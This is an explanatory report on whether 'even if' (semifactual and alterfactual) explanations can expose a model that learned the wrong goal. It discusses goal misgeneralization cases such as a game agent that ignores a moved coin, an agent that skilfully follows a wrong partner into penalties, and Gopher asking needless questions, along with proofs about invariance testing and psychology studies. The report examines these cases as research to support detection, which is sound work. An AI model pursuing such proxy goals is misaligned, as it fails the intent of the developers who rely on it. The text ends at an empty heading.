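# Can invariance explanations reveal when a model has learned the wrong goal?

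## The kinds of explanation and what it means to learn the wrong goal

An agent trained only on game levels with a coin at the far end may have learned to fetch the coin or to reach the end of the level. Its training behaviour doesn't show which goal it learned, because both lead to the same place on every training level.

The difference shows when the coin is moved. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) did this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and their agent generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end. In a less transparent task, nobody may know what to move. Explainable AI is the field that builds methods for showing people why a model made a decision. One family of these methods alters an input and reports what happens to the decision. Most of them look for a change that alters the decision, but a smaller and newer group looks for a change that leaves it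 the same. The question is whether seeing what makes no difference to a model helps people notice that it learned the wrong goal.

### Shortcuts and wrong goals

The *intended feature* is the property of the input that the developers wanted the decision to depend on, in this case the coin. A *proxy* is a property that went together with the intended feature in training and that the model may have learned instead, such as the end of the level. Research on classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories, uses other terms for much the same problem. A *spurious feature* predicts the right answer in the training data but is not a reason for it, and a *shortcut* is a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature and fails when the correlation breaks. *A Rationale-Centric Framework for Human-in-the-loop Machine Learning* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) includes a hostile film review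 that any reader would call negative because of the phrases "100% bad" and "brain cell killing". The model also relied on "acting and plot". In another example, the title *Soylent Green* counted towards a positive verdict.

*Goal misgeneralization* is the version of this problem that occurs in agents: the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one. Langosco and colleagues define it for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to choose actions that earn a numerical reward R. Suppose the environment changes and the system still acts capably, but earns little of R because it appears to optimise some other reward R′. R is then the intended objective and R′ is the behavioural objective. To make "appears" more precise, they compare two hypotheses about what produced a recorded run τ. The first is that something pursuing a reward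 produced it. The probability of the run under this hypothesis is p_agt(τ), which averages over candidate rewards according to their prior plausibility. The second is that a policy with no aim (a "device") produced it, and the probability of the run is then p_dev(τ). A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little of R in the new environment and p_agt(τ) is on average larger than p_dev(τ).

A model can learn the wrong goal in this way only if training was varied enough to teach it robust skills and some proxy tracked the reward during training but stops tracking it later. Langosco and colleagues consider both conditions weak, since most real problems meet them. Whether the model then learns the proxy depends on what its architecture and training algorithm favour. They expect it to do so when the proxy is simpler than the intended objective or provides reward more often along the way.

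*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the concept beyond reinforcement learning. Two settings of a model's parameters can score equally well on the training data and still behave differently elsewhere. Which one training produces depends on the model's built-in biases and on chance, such as the random starting values of the parameters. Under the paper's definition, goal misgeneralization occurs when a model has the capabilities to achieve the intended goal in a new setting, but its behaviour there fits a different goal instead. The model need not have an inner representation of a goal, or anything like a desire. This definition suits the present question because it identifies a wrong goal by behaviour across situations, and invariance explanations describe behaviour on altered inputs.

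One of their cases involves no reward training. They gave Gopher, an early large language model, ten worked examples in which the computer asked the user for the values of unknown variables and then evaluated a sum. Each sum had exactly two unknowns. When given 6 + 2, which has none, Gopher asked "What's 6?" It could do the arithmetic, but its behaviour fitted the goal of asking at least one question before answering. Much stronger models have since replaced Gopher, so the case illustrates the definition but doesn't show how current systems behave.

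Goal misgeneralization differs from both plain incompetence and faulty specification, where the designers reward the wrong behaviour and the agent learns it. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of capability. When they instead replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and incurred repeated penalties, which is goal misgeneralization.

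A classifier's shortcut resembles an agent's wrong goal in that both work on the training distribution and fail off it, and both arise because something else in the data was an equally good guide to success. But Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent's competence can be separated, roughly, into knowing how the environment works and knowing what earns reward. An observer can therefore establish that an agent is still skilled but is pursuing the wrong goal. A classifier only outputs a label, and when the label is wrong, it is much harder to tell which kind of knowledge is missing. An agent that capably pursues the wrong goal can also steer itself into states that a merely confused one would never reach. In the sphere game, for example, such an agent incurred penalties, while one that did nothing would have scored about zero. Evidence that an explanation exposes a classifier's shortcut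 is therefore relevant to agents, but it does not automatically carry over to them.

### Three explanations of one refused loan

Suppose a bank's model awards one point for every $1,000 of income and one for every ten points of credit score, approves applications with at least 100 points, and does not use gender. An applicant with an income of $20,000 and a credit score of 400 has 60 points, so the model rejects the application. The *decision boundary* is the set of inputs at which the decision switches, which here is every combination of income and credit score worth exactly 100 points. The applicant is 40 points below it.

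| Explanation | What the applicant reads | Points after the change | Relation to the decision boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | "If only your income were $60,000, the bank would have approved the loan." | 100 | Crosses it, barely |
| Semifactual | "Even if your income doubled to $40,000, the bank would still refuse." | 80 | Moves towards it and stops short |
| Alterfactual | "No matter what your gender is, the bank would still refuse." | 60 | Moves parallel to it |

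A *counterfactual explanation* shows a change, usually a small one, that alters the decision. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) defines finding one as an optimisation problem, where the goal is to find the change δ with the lowest cost θ(δ) among those that make the model h give the desired answer. Cost here means the effort of making the change in the real world. A credit score of 800 would also get this applicant the loan, and the costs that the method's designer assigned to the two changes determine which one the applicant hears about.

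A *semifactual explanation* changes the input, usually towards the decision boundary, without changing the decision. In *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, Aryal and Keane (2026) call the feature that changes the *key feature*. The *hidden feature* is the unchanged feature that keeps the decision the same. Here income is the key feature and the poor credit score is the hidden one. They observe that good semifactuals often change the key feature as much as possible without changing the decision, so "even if you earned $59,000" would be a better explanation than the doubled income because it is more surprising and still true.

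An *alterfactual explanation* changes an input's irrelevant features as much as possible without changing the model's decision or the input's distance from the decision boundary. *Alterfactual Explanations* (Mertes, Karle and colleagues, 2022) introduced the idea and defined it formally. For an input x, a model M and a decision boundary B, the alterfactual is the altered input a furthest from x that satisfies M(a) = M(x) and d(a, B) = d(x, B), where d measures distance. The change is large because a small one would leave the reader unsure whether a larger one might have mattered. The 2022 paper applied the idea only to an imaginary AI. *Relevant Irrelevance* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2024) later presented a generator of alterfactuals for real image classifiers.

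Their argument for the new type of explanation bears directly on hidden biases. A counterfactual about income shows a rejected applicant that income matters, but it does not rule out that skin colour mattered too. The statement "No matter what your skin colour is, the decision would not change" addresses that suspicion, whereas no number of counterfactuals about income can.

There is no settled name for semifactuals and alterfactuals together, so this report uses *invariance explanation* for any explanation showing a change that leaves a model's decision the same.

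### Should an "even if" explanation change something that matters?

The types are less clearly defined in the literature than in the table. Artelt and colleagues report that semifactuals, unlike counterfactuals, have no universally accepted formalization, and the versions in use would give the same applicant different explanations. One version changes only a few features and keeps the distance to the boundary the same or reduces it. The doubled income qualifies, but so does the switch of gender, so this version includes alterfactuals. Another looks for the *minimum sufficient reason*, the smallest set of features whose present values guarantee the refusal regardless of the others. For the applicant, that set is income and credit score together, because a good enough value of either could make up for a bad value of the other. Gender is not in the set. A further version, the *maximum change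 allowed*, measures how much of the input can change before the decision flips, without limiting the number of features changed. It could change all three features at once, which would tell the applicant nothing about any one of them. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) bases the choice partly on the user's preferences. Its example is a job candidate whom a firm would hire even if the candidate had asked for remote work and a salary of at least $5,000, or even if the candidate had asked for remote, part-time work. Which of these to show depends on the candidate's preferences among the features.

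Researchers disagree about whether semifactuals change relevant or irrelevant features. Mertes and colleagues hold that semifactuals modify relevant features and stop before the decision changes, so they thought irrelevant features needed a separate type of explanation. Lu and colleagues ask people to mark the words that justify a review's label, then replace some of the other words and call the result a semifactual because the label stays the same. That label is the correct answer as people judge it, and they use the altered reviews to train the model. Their semifactuals therefore show what should make no difference to the model, whereas a semifactual explanation shows what actually makes none.

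Philosophers divide along a similar line. In *Counterfactuals, irrelevant semifactuals and the $1.000.000 bet*, Gundersen and Kallestrup (2023) define an irrelevant semifactual as a conditional whose second half is true anyway and whose first half has no bearing on it. For example, you would have read this sentence even if a butterfly in Brazil had drunk some extra nectar. Such a conditional stays true if you negate its first half, much as the bank's refusal stands for either gender. Gundersen and Kallestrup treat irrelevant semifactuals as always true, but under the semantics in Vidal's (2017) *A Compositional Semantics for 'Even If' Conditionals*, conditionals whose halves have no connection are false.

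The sentence about doubled income is true of a model that relies heavily on income. Anyone who takes every "even if" as proof that a feature is irrelevant will misread it, and they cannot tell this from the wording alone. On a related point, *"Even if" Explanations* (Aryal and Keane, 2023) required that a semifactual hold "other things being equal", so that the unchanged outcome does not depend on subtle interactions with other features. By 2026, Aryal and Keane had come to think that semifactuals do not seem to carry that assumption and instead lead the reader to ask which other feature is keeping the decision the same. The 2023 paper also ruled out, on grounds of fairness, any semifactual whose key feature is a proxy variable. That is sensible advice for a bank writing to its customers but unhelpful for someone looking for a wrong goal, because the proxy is among the things most worth varying.

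### From "even if" sentences to a test for wrong goals

Philosophers studied these sentences long before computer scientists did. Goodman (1947), in *The Problem of Counterfactual Conditionals*, read "even if the match had been scratched, it would not have lit" as a denial that scratching would have lit it. Bennett's *'Even if...'*, a 2003 book chapter that reworks a 1982 paper, analysed what the word "even" adds. The idea entered AI under other names through case-based reasoning, which explains a decision by pointing to a similar past case. From 2004, researchers in that field noticed that the most similar case is not always the most convincing one. Aryal and Keane (2024), in *Even-Ifs From If-Onlys*, give the example of Mary, whom a bank has turned down. Citing another refused applicant with a much higher credit score justifies the decision more convincingly than citing one just like her.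 Kenny and Keane reconnected this work with the older literature around 2020 and called such explanations "semi-factuals". Interest has grown since, but in 2024 Aryal and Keane counted perhaps fewer than ten distinct methods for computing semifactuals, against possibly more than 150 for counterfactuals. That year, other groups extended semifactuals to game-playing agents and to *reward models*, which learn from human preferences to score a language model's answers during training.

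For the agent and its coin, an invariance explanation would move the coin and show the agent taking the same route, so it ignores the intended feature. A counterfactual explanation would move the end of the level and show the route changing, so the agent follows the proxy. Both point to the wrong goal. But "no matter where the coin is, the agent runs to the end" has the same form as "no matter what your gender is, the bank would refuse". Readers must already know what the developers intended to see why the first is alarming and the second reassuring. A person or an algorithm must also have chosen to move the coin. Experimenters can control all of this by starting with a model whose wrong goal they already know. They can then test which kind of explanation reveals that goal, to whom, and given what prior knowledge of the intended feature and its likely proxies.

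## What an unchanged decision can and cannot prove

When developers remove the intended feature from an input and the decision stays the same, how much they learn about the model depends on what else could have kept the decision the same. With one intended feature and one proxy, there are four cases, because the decision may or may not respond to each.

| Does the decision respond to the intended feature? | Does it respond to the proxy? | What this suggests about the learned goal |
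|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The model learned the intended goal. |
| No | Yes | The model learned the proxy instead. |
| Yes | Yes | The model learned a mixture, and may need both features. |
| No | No | Either feature is enough by itself, or the model follows something else. |

An agent in the second row runs to the end of the level wherever the coin is. An agent in the third row might go for the coin only when the coin is near the end. An agent in the fourth row may just run to the right, which leads to both the coin and the end of the level during training.

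Research on adversarial examples, which are inputs constructed to fool a model, distinguishes two faults. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) compares a classifier with an oracle that always gives the right answer. The classifier is too sensitive if a change to the input alters its answer but not the oracle's, and too invariant if a change alters the oracle's answer but not its own. A counterfactual about a proxy shows the first fault, and an invariance explanation about the intended feature shows the second. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) treats the two faults as a trade-off, which is a reason to test for both.

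The comparison with the oracle matters, because an unchanged decision counts against a model only if the change should have altered it.

### Four rules that fit the same training data

An invented example shows how much the inference can establish. Let S be the intended feature and P the proxy, each present (1) or absent (0). The model answers yes or no, and the developers want a yes exactly when S is present. Every training input has both features or neither, so four rules fit the training data perfectly: "S", "P", "S or P" and "S and P". The developers think the model probably learned what they intended, so they give "S" a probability of 0.7 and each of the others 0.1.

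They run two tests. The first starts from S = P = 1, where every rule gives a yes, and removes S. The answer stays yes under "P" and under "S or P", since P is still there. The second starts from S = P = 0, where every rule gives a no, and adds S. The answer stays no under "P" and under "S and P", since P is still missing. Only under "P" does the answer stay the same in both tests.

| Rule | Remove S from S = P = 1 | Add S to S = P = 0 | Prior | Probability if the first answer is unchanged | Probability if both are unchanged |
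|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "S" | Changes | Changes | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| "P" | Unchanged | Unchanged | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| "S or P" | Unchanged | Changes | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| "S and P" | Changes | Unchanged | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose both answers stay the same. The first result lowers the probability of the intended rule from 0.7 to 0. The two rules that predicted this result had a combined prior of 0.2, so the probability of "P" rises to 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. The second result eliminates "S or P" and leaves "P" with a probability of 1. A single unchanged decision can therefore prove that the model did not learn the intended rule, even if it doesn't show which wrong rule the model learned.

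Real models follow their rules less consistently. If the model departs from its rule at random on one altered input in twenty, the probability of "P" goes from 0.1 to 0.41 and then to 0.89, and the intended rule still has a probability of about 0.02. Further tests on other inputs would be needed to establish which rule the model follows.

Necessity and sufficiency describe the same pattern in more general terms. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) starts from definitions by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. For an input that has S and gets a yes, the probability that S is a necessary cause is the chance that removing S would turn the yes into a no. For an input that lacks S and gets a no, the probability that S is a sufficient cause is the chance that adding S would produce a yes. So the first test in the example checks necessity and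 the second checks sufficiency. S is sufficient but not necessary under "S or P", necessary but not sufficient under "S and P", and neither under "P".

Watson and colleagues themselves propose simpler measures. A factor's sufficiency is P(yes | factor), the share of inputs with the factor that get a yes. Its necessity is P(factor | yes), the share of inputs with a yes that have the factor. Both depend on the distribution of inputs used to calculate them, which Watson and colleagues call the context. For a model that follows "P", S scores a perfect 1 on both measures over the training inputs, because every training input has either both S and P or neither. If all four combinations of S and P are equally common, S drops to 0.5 on both measures while P stays at 1. A method that samples only from data like the training data cannot show that this model follows P rather than S, however many samples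 it takes.

### What the tester has to know

A model that follows "P" outputs yes on the input with P but without S. Someone who started from S = P = 1 reached that input by removing S, and would report an invariance explanation, "even without S, the answer is still yes." Someone who started from S = P = 0 reached it by adding P, and would report a counterfactual, "if only P had been there, the answer would have been yes." Both explanations rest on the model's output for the same input, so logic alone gives neither type an advantage. Jacobsen and colleagues likewise point out that if the size of the change has no limit, one altered input can display either of their two faults, depending on the input it is compared with.

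The advantage of removing S is that developers need to know only what should matter, which they already know at least roughly. They can leave everything else in place, including proxies that nobody has thought of. But if the decision is still yes without S, that result does not identify P. A counterfactual can identify P, provided that someone suspects it or an automatic search can vary it. When Watson and colleagues searched for the smallest changes that would make a spam filter accept an email, they first reduced each email to about ten components, such as the sender, the subject and the first sentence. Their search could find that a more ordinary sender's address was enough, but not a proxy that none of the components recorded.

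An invariance explanation can also name the proxy if it comes with a reason. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) uses a looser notion than the minimum sufficient reason. Its *sufficient reason* is a set of characteristics that guarantees the decision and would no longer do so if any were dropped. It need not be the smallest such set, so one decision may have many sufficient reasons. A decision holds "even if" some characteristics were different, "because" of certain others, when those others are the only sufficient reason left after the change.

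Their example is a college that admits applicants who passed the entrance exam and meet at least one further condition: an earlier application, a high grade average, work experience or a rich hometown. Susan passed the exam, has high grades and comes from a rich town, but has no work experience and has never applied before. The college would admit her even if her grades were low, because she passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown. If nobody at the college meant hometowns to count, they can learn from this explanation that hometowns do count. In the terms of the previous section, the grades are the key feature and the "because" clause states the hidden one.

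In the S and P example, the corresponding sentence is "even without S the answer is yes, because of P". This is true under "P" but also under "S or P", so it is no better than the first test at telling those two rules apart. Such a sentence also exists only when a single sufficient reason remains. The method needs a classifier that a program can translate into a suitable Boolean circuit, a network of "and", "or" and "not" operations with the same inputs and outputs as the classifier. Darwiche and Hirth note that such translations exist for some types of neural network.

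### Overdetermination and the unnoticed proxy

The two mixed rules each passed one test because of *overdetermination*, which means that two or more features are each enough for the decision, so changing only one of them has no effect. The presence of either feature is enough for a yes under "S or P", and the absence of either is enough for a no under "S and P".

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, connects this difficulty to the philosopher David Lewis's account of causal dependence, in which an event depends on a cause only if it would not have occurred without that cause. By that standard, a yes under "S or P" depends on neither feature when both are present. Lewis held that such dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary. Mueller argues that researchers who alter a neural network's internal components and watch the output will systematically miss components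 that would each have produced the effect alone. The same argument applies to features of the input.

Mueller also retells an example in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and lives. The hiker would also have lived if the boulder had never moved, but ducked because it did. An outcome can therefore stay the same even when the events leading to it change. An agent might swerve towards a moved coin and still finish at the end of the level. Whether its "decision" has changed depends on whether the tester records its path or only where it finishes.

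The hiring model in *Even-if Explanations* is overdetermined in the same way as "S or P". It accepts exactly those who work full-time or ask for less than $5,000 a month, so the candidate would still have been accepted if they had asked for $5,000 or more, or for part-time work, but not both. The paper describes semifactuals as showing which sets of features are irrelevant to the classification, but this holds only for the candidate in question. Salary and hours each look irrelevant to this candidate's result, even though together they determine every decision the model makes.

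Changing several features at once avoids this problem but can create another, because their effects may cancel. Darwiche and Hirth describe a classifier that outputs yes when Z is present and X and Y are either both present or both absent. When all three are present, changing either X or Y alone alters the decision, but changing both does not. A semifactual that makes the largest possible change would therefore alter X and Y together and suggest that neither matters. As *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) explains, a change that violates a necessary reason alters either the decision or the reason for it. *Even-if Explanations* acknowledges the problem and accepts a semifactual as meaningful only if no smaller part of the same change would have altered the decision.

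So far the developers' list of rules has been complete. Suppose training contained a third feature, Q, which always equalled S and P and which nobody noticed. The rule "Q" passes both tests, as "P" does. If "Q" should have had a prior of 0.1 and the intended rule 0.6, "P" and "Q" would both end at 0.5. The developers would still be right that the model ignores S, but they would have no grounds for concluding that it uses P rather than Q.

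Another possible rule follows the majority of S, P and Q. It also gives the same answer in both tests, because P and Q outvote S each time. But it does use S, which decides the answer whenever P and Q disagree. Two unchanged decisions therefore do not prove that the model ignores the intended feature, although they still prove that it did not learn the intended rule.

Someone who tests only the suspected proxy, P, is worse off, because under "Q" changing P has no effect, and the natural but mistaken conclusion is that the model has no shortcut. The best logical argument for starting with the intended feature is that this test can catch a model that relies on a proxy nobody has imagined.

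### Does an unchanged decision show that a system is fair?

Mertes and colleagues make a stronger claim for invariance explanations than the one above. They write that their sentence about skin colour ascertains that the lending system is fair in that respect. One unchanged decision cannot do that, as the imaginary AI in their own study illustrates. It classifies a historical document as forged if it has at most 50 words, or if it has between 51 and 150 words and the parchment is light or medium in colour. Their sample document has 40 words on dark parchment. The accompanying alterfactual makes the parchment light, and the verdict is still "forged". For a document of 100 words, however, the colour decides the verdict. If a lending system used skin colour in the same way, an applicant with a 40-word file would be told, correctly, that a different skin colour would not have changed the decision,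 even though the system discriminates by skin colour in other cases.

Strictly, that alterfactual breaks the paper's rule that the distance to the decision boundary must stay the same. The dark document needs 11 more words to pass as authentic, while the light one would need 111. Enforcing the rule would have caught this case, but it does not catch all of them.

Darwiche and Hirth distinguish biased decisions from biased classifiers, which the fairness claim conflates. A *decision* is biased if changing only protected features, such as gender, ethnicity or zip code, could alter it. A *classifier* is biased if at least one of its decisions is. They imagine a college that admits applicants who have good grades and also meet at least one of three conditions: they passed the entrance exam, are male or come from a rich hometown. Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich town.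 The college would admit her whatever her gender or hometown, so the decision about her is unbiased. Nancy and Heather also have good grades but failed the exam. They differ only in that Heather's hometown is rich, and the college admits Heather but rejects Nancy.

Lisa's case contains evidence of bias that the unchanged decision doesn't show. She has two sufficient reasons for admission: good grades with the exam, and good grades with the hometown. Darwiche and Hirth prove that a classifier is biased exactly when some decision has a sufficient reason that includes a protected feature, so the reason that includes Lisa's hometown is enough to show that the college's classifier is biased. The full list of reasons behind an unbiased decision can therefore reveal a biased classifier, but if one decision's list contains no protected features, the classifier may still be biased.

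Overdetermination can hide bias even in the individual decision. Bob has good grades, failed the exam, is male and comes from a rich hometown. The college would admit him even if he were a woman, because of his hometown, and even if his hometown were poor, because he is a man. Each fact alone suggests that the decision was fair, but the college rejected Nancy, a woman from a poor town with the same academic record. The condition about distance does not reveal the bias. Bob is one changed characteristic away from rejection both before and after a change of gender, since bad grades alone would get him rejected.

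An unchanged decision also cannot rule out the influence of correlated features. If a bank's model never receives skin colour as an input, changing the applicant's skin colour cannot alter the decision, but the applicant's zip code may carry much of the same information. Watson and colleagues give an example from a German credit dataset in which a model scored a 23-year-old man negatively. When they let each feature vary independently, their program did not list a change of sex alone among the changes that could reverse the score. When they used an assumed causal model, so that changing one feature also altered whatever depends on it, the list did include a change of sex. Both results are correct, because the first concerns an otherwise identical application from a woman and the second concerns the application the same person might have made had he been a woman. Testing the model cannot settle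 which of the two matters for fairness, since that is a moral and legal question.

A single input is enough to show that a model learned the wrong rule, if the decision stayed the same there when it should have changed. Showing that a system is unbiased is harder, because the decision must stay the same at every input, both when the protected feature changes and when features correlated with it change. Invariance explanations are therefore much better suited to revealing wrong rules than to showing that a system is unbiased, as Mertes and colleagues intended.

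### From one input to all of them

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) proves that every feature of a classifier with yes-or-no inputs either alters the decision at some input when changed alone or never matters. Checking one input takes two runs of the model, but proving that a feature never matters means ruling out every input. A model with 30 such features has 2²⁹ pairs of inputs to compare, or about 537 million. For neural networks this problem is coNP-complete. A single counterexample quickly refutes the claim that a feature never matters, but nobody knows a method that quickly confirms it for every network where it is true. It is even harder to find out whether a feature appears in any of the minimal reasons for one particular decision, which is what revealed the college in Lisa's case.

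*Even-if Explanations* establishes how hard it is to find a semifactual with the maximum change allowed. The difficulty depends on the model:

- For a perceptron, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold, a fast algorithm exists. It ranks the features by how much support for the present decision each change would cost, then changes the cheapest ones until one more would alter the decision.
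- For decision trees and a more general family of diagrams, the problem is also easy.
- For neural networks with hidden layers, deciding whether a semifactual with at least k changes exists is NP-complete. Checking a proposed answer is quick, but no known method quickly finds one in every case.

For each of these models, finding the smallest counterfactual is exactly as hard, so computational difficulty gives no reason to prefer either type of explanation. Minimum sufficient reasons are even harder to find for neural networks, because checking even one candidate set of features requires showing that no combination of values for the other features changes the decision.

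These results concern worst cases and the best possible explanations. Artelt and colleagues stress that this kind of hardness does not make explanations useless, and that methods with no guarantee of finding the best explanation often find useful ones. They suggest accepting a reasonable explanation instead of requiring the optimal one. For detecting a wrong goal, a reasonable explanation is nearly as useful. Once the model has run on an input without S and still answered yes, that finding remains true even if a larger change would also have left the answer the same. But if a program searches for a case in which skin colour alters the decision and finds none, there may be no such case, or the program may have missed it.

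Instead of searching, some researchers use verification programs to prove what a network does over a whole region of inputs. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) obtains provably sufficient explanations for neural networks this way, but the guarantee covers only inputs within a fixed radius of the original. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (November 2026) reduces the number of verification runs from exponential to linear for certain models with limited interactions between features, but reports that existing verifiers still do not scale to state-of-the-art networks. For the largest models, the claim that a decision holds "no matter what" is therefore still a generalisation from the inputs that someone tried.

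Those inputs may also be ones no user would ever supply. *Hard to Explain* (2024) considers a classifier of handwritten zeros and ones. A set of pixels may determine the answer for every genuine image of a digit and still not count as a sufficient reason, because some meaningless pattern in the remaining pixels would change the answer. Strange inputs can also produce invariance. Jacobsen and colleagues constructed images that looked like one object, but an image classifier gave them exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as a picture of a different object. Stronger classifiers have since replaced those of 2018, but with any model, a failure on an artificial image may reveal little about what the model relies on in ordinary photographs.

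Restricting tests to plausible inputs makes the search harder. According to Artelt and colleagues, finding a counterfactual for a perceptron goes from easy to NP-complete once a neural network must classify the result as plausible. The restriction can also exclude informative inputs. In the S and P example, the only informative inputs are the two that never occurred in training, so a method that rejects everything unlike the training data would reject both. The tester needs an input that is new to the model but could occur in use, such as a level with the coin in a different place.

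## Psychology experiments on "even if" reasoning

After a tester finds an input where the model should have changed its decision but didn't, a reader has to draw the right conclusion from the explanation. An invariance explanation ("even if") and a counterfactual ("if only") can be based on the same output but may leave readers with different beliefs about it. Psychologists began comparing the two phrases in the late 1990s, using stories about races, meals and car accidents. Their participants, mostly students, judged everyday events and never looked for a fault in a machine. The results therefore show how people read such sentences, and only indirectly whether they would notice that a model had learned the wrong goal.

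### Two accounts of how people understand "even if"

According to the mental-model account, people understand a sentence by simulating the possibilities it is about. A sentence about what might have happened brings two possibilities to mind, the one it describes and the one it implies actually happened. McCloy and Byrne (2002), in *Semifactual “even if” thinking*, give the example of a man who did not jump for a ball and did not catch it.

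| What people hear | What they imagine | What they take to be the facts |
|---|---|---|
| "If only he had jumped, he would have caught the ball." | He jumped and caught it. | He did not jump and did not catch it. |
| "Even if he had jumped, he would not have caught the ball." | He jumped and did not catch it. | He did not jump and did not catch it. |

In an "if only" thought, the man catches the ball only if he jumps, so jumping looks like a cause. In an "even if" thought, he misses the ball whether or not he jumps, so jumping looks irrelevant. McCloy and Byrne therefore predicted that "if only" thoughts would make an event seem more important and "even if" thoughts would make it seem less important.

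Handley and Feeney (2007), in *Semifactual*, accept that this account fits the data on reasoning, but object that it does not explain how people arrive at the two possibilities. They base their own account on the suppositional theory of conditionals, in which a person who hears "if A, then B" supposes that A is true, adjusts their other beliefs to fit, and then judges how likely B is. The listener infers the facts from what the speaker seems to be hinting. For example, a speaker who says "even if he had jumped" hints that he did not jump and that he missed the ball.

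The two accounts are hard to tell apart because in both, people end up with the same possibilities in mind. Gómez-Sánchez, Ruiz-Ballesteros and Moreno-Ríos (2020), in *How children and adults keep track of real information when thinking counterfactually*, identify the clearest difference, which is that people mentally label each possibility as real or imagined in the mental-model account but not in the other. If people easily forget these labels, they could draw the right conclusion from a sentence and still be confused about what actually happened.

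Gómez-Sánchez and colleagues tested 54 adults and 96 schoolchildren for this confusion. In one story, an alarm clock has just woken a child when his sister comes in to fetch a toy. A police officer who saw this begins a sentence with either "If his sister had entered silently" or "Even if his sister had entered silently". Participants first said whether the child would have been awake or asleep. The right answer is awake, because of the alarm. They then said whether the officer had really seen the sister enter silently. The right answer is no.

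Adults got 89% of the first kind of question right but 72% of the second. After "even if", children under about 11 got 39% of the second kind right, which is worse than guessing, so they tended to mistake the imagined event for the real one. Forgetting the labels would explain this pattern, but a defender of the suppositional theory could reply that the participants missed the speaker's hint. The mental-model account also wrongly predicted that the two phrases would be equally hard on the second kind of question. The children got 57% right after "if" and 45% after "even if".

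Eye movements may provide a better test. Byrne (2026), in *Imaginative Thought*, describes an experiment in which people looked at pictures while hearing "if there had been roses then there would have been lilies". They looked at the picture of roses and lilies at first, but within a few hundred milliseconds they looked at the same picture with a cross through it, and then went back and forth between the two. People who heard "if there are roses then there are lilies" mostly kept looking at the picture without the cross. The speed of the shift suggests that people understand the first sentence from the start as partly about the facts, that there were no roses and no lilies, though a very quick guess about what the speaker meant could produce the same eye movements.

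On both accounts, a reader of "even if" concludes that the event made no difference, so it matters little to someone inspecting a model which one is right.

### The runner and the painkiller

McCloy and Byrne's first experiment tested whether that belief shows up in people's judgements. They asked 367 undergraduates at Trinity College Dublin to imagine being a runner in the Irish Olympic team who sprains an ankle the day before the 400 metres. The trainer offers two legal painkillers, a well-known one that can cause nausea and drowsiness and a newer one whose side effects nobody knows yet. The runner takes the well-known drug, feels nauseous and tired on the day of the race, and finishes fourth, missing the bronze medal by a tenth of a second.

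The story had three endings. Some students read that athletes who took the newer drug had no side effects, others read that those athletes had the same side effects, and the rest read nothing about those athletes. Some students then imagined what the runner would think in the following days and completed a sentence beginning "if only" or "even if", while others skipped this task. This made nine groups of about 40 students. All of them rated, from 1 to 9, how much they regretted taking the well-known drug, how bad they felt, how much they blamed themselves, and how far their choice of drug had led to their failure to win a medal.

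| | Choice of drug as a cause | Regret | Feeling bad | Self-blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed an "even if" thought | 4.82 | 5.29 | 6.68 | 4.85 |
| Completed an "if only" thought | 5.23 | 5.36 | 7.29 | 5.35 |
| Completed no thought | 5.67 | 5.88 | 7.30 | 5.25 |
| Newer drug had the same side effects | 4.26 | 4.08 | 7.07 | 4.99 |
| Newer drug had no side effects | 6.23 | 6.78 | 7.06 | 5.25 |
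| No information about the newer drug | 5.25 | 5.73 | 7.16 | 5.24 |

Completing an "even if" thought lowered the average causal rating to 4.82, from 5.67 after no thought. This was the only reliable difference among the three tasks. McCloy and Byrne had predicted that completing an "if only" thought would raise the rating, but the average was 5.23, lower than after no thought, but not reliably so.

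The endings had a clearer effect. Compared with students who knew nothing about the newer drug, those who read that it had the same side effects rated the choice 0.99 points lower as a cause, and those who read that it had no side effects rated the choice 0.98 points higher. Both differences were reliable.

Summaries of this experiment tend to overstate the contrast between the phrases. In their abstract, McCloy and Byrne write that "if only" thoughts lead people to judge an event more causally related to the outcome, and that generating such thoughts increases regret. Neither happened when students completed the thoughts themselves. McCloy and Byrne also conclude that semifactual thinking reduces causal judgements compared with counterfactual thinking, which is true of the endings but not reliably true of the completed thoughts. When Byrne retold the study in 2026, she accurately described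 how causal judgements rose or fell with what participants knew about the other painkiller, but left out the weaker results for the completed thoughts.

McCloy and Byrne suggest that the completed thoughts had less effect because students could complete the sentence however they liked. Some wrote about the accident in training rather than the drug, and a thought such as "if only I hadn't sprained my ankle" is no reason to rate the choice of drug more highly.

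An explanation of a model's decision resembles the endings more than the completed thoughts, because it names the feature that changed and reports what happened. Judging by the endings, neither type of explanation is stronger. Learning that the newer drug would have made no difference lowered the rating about as much as learning that it would have made a difference raised it. For an agent that ignores the coin, an explanation that a change would have made no difference should weaken the belief that the agent wants the coin, and an explanation that a change would have made a difference should strengthen the suspicion that it wants to reach the end of the level.

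Students who read that both drugs had the same side effects still gave the choice an average causal rating of 4.26, well above the minimum of 1. One possible reason is that the chosen drug did make the runner ill, even though the newer drug would have done so too. This is similar to the overdetermination problem. If the model follows "S or P", a reader told that "even without S, the answer is yes" would be wrong to conclude that S does not matter.

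### Which alternatives come to mind

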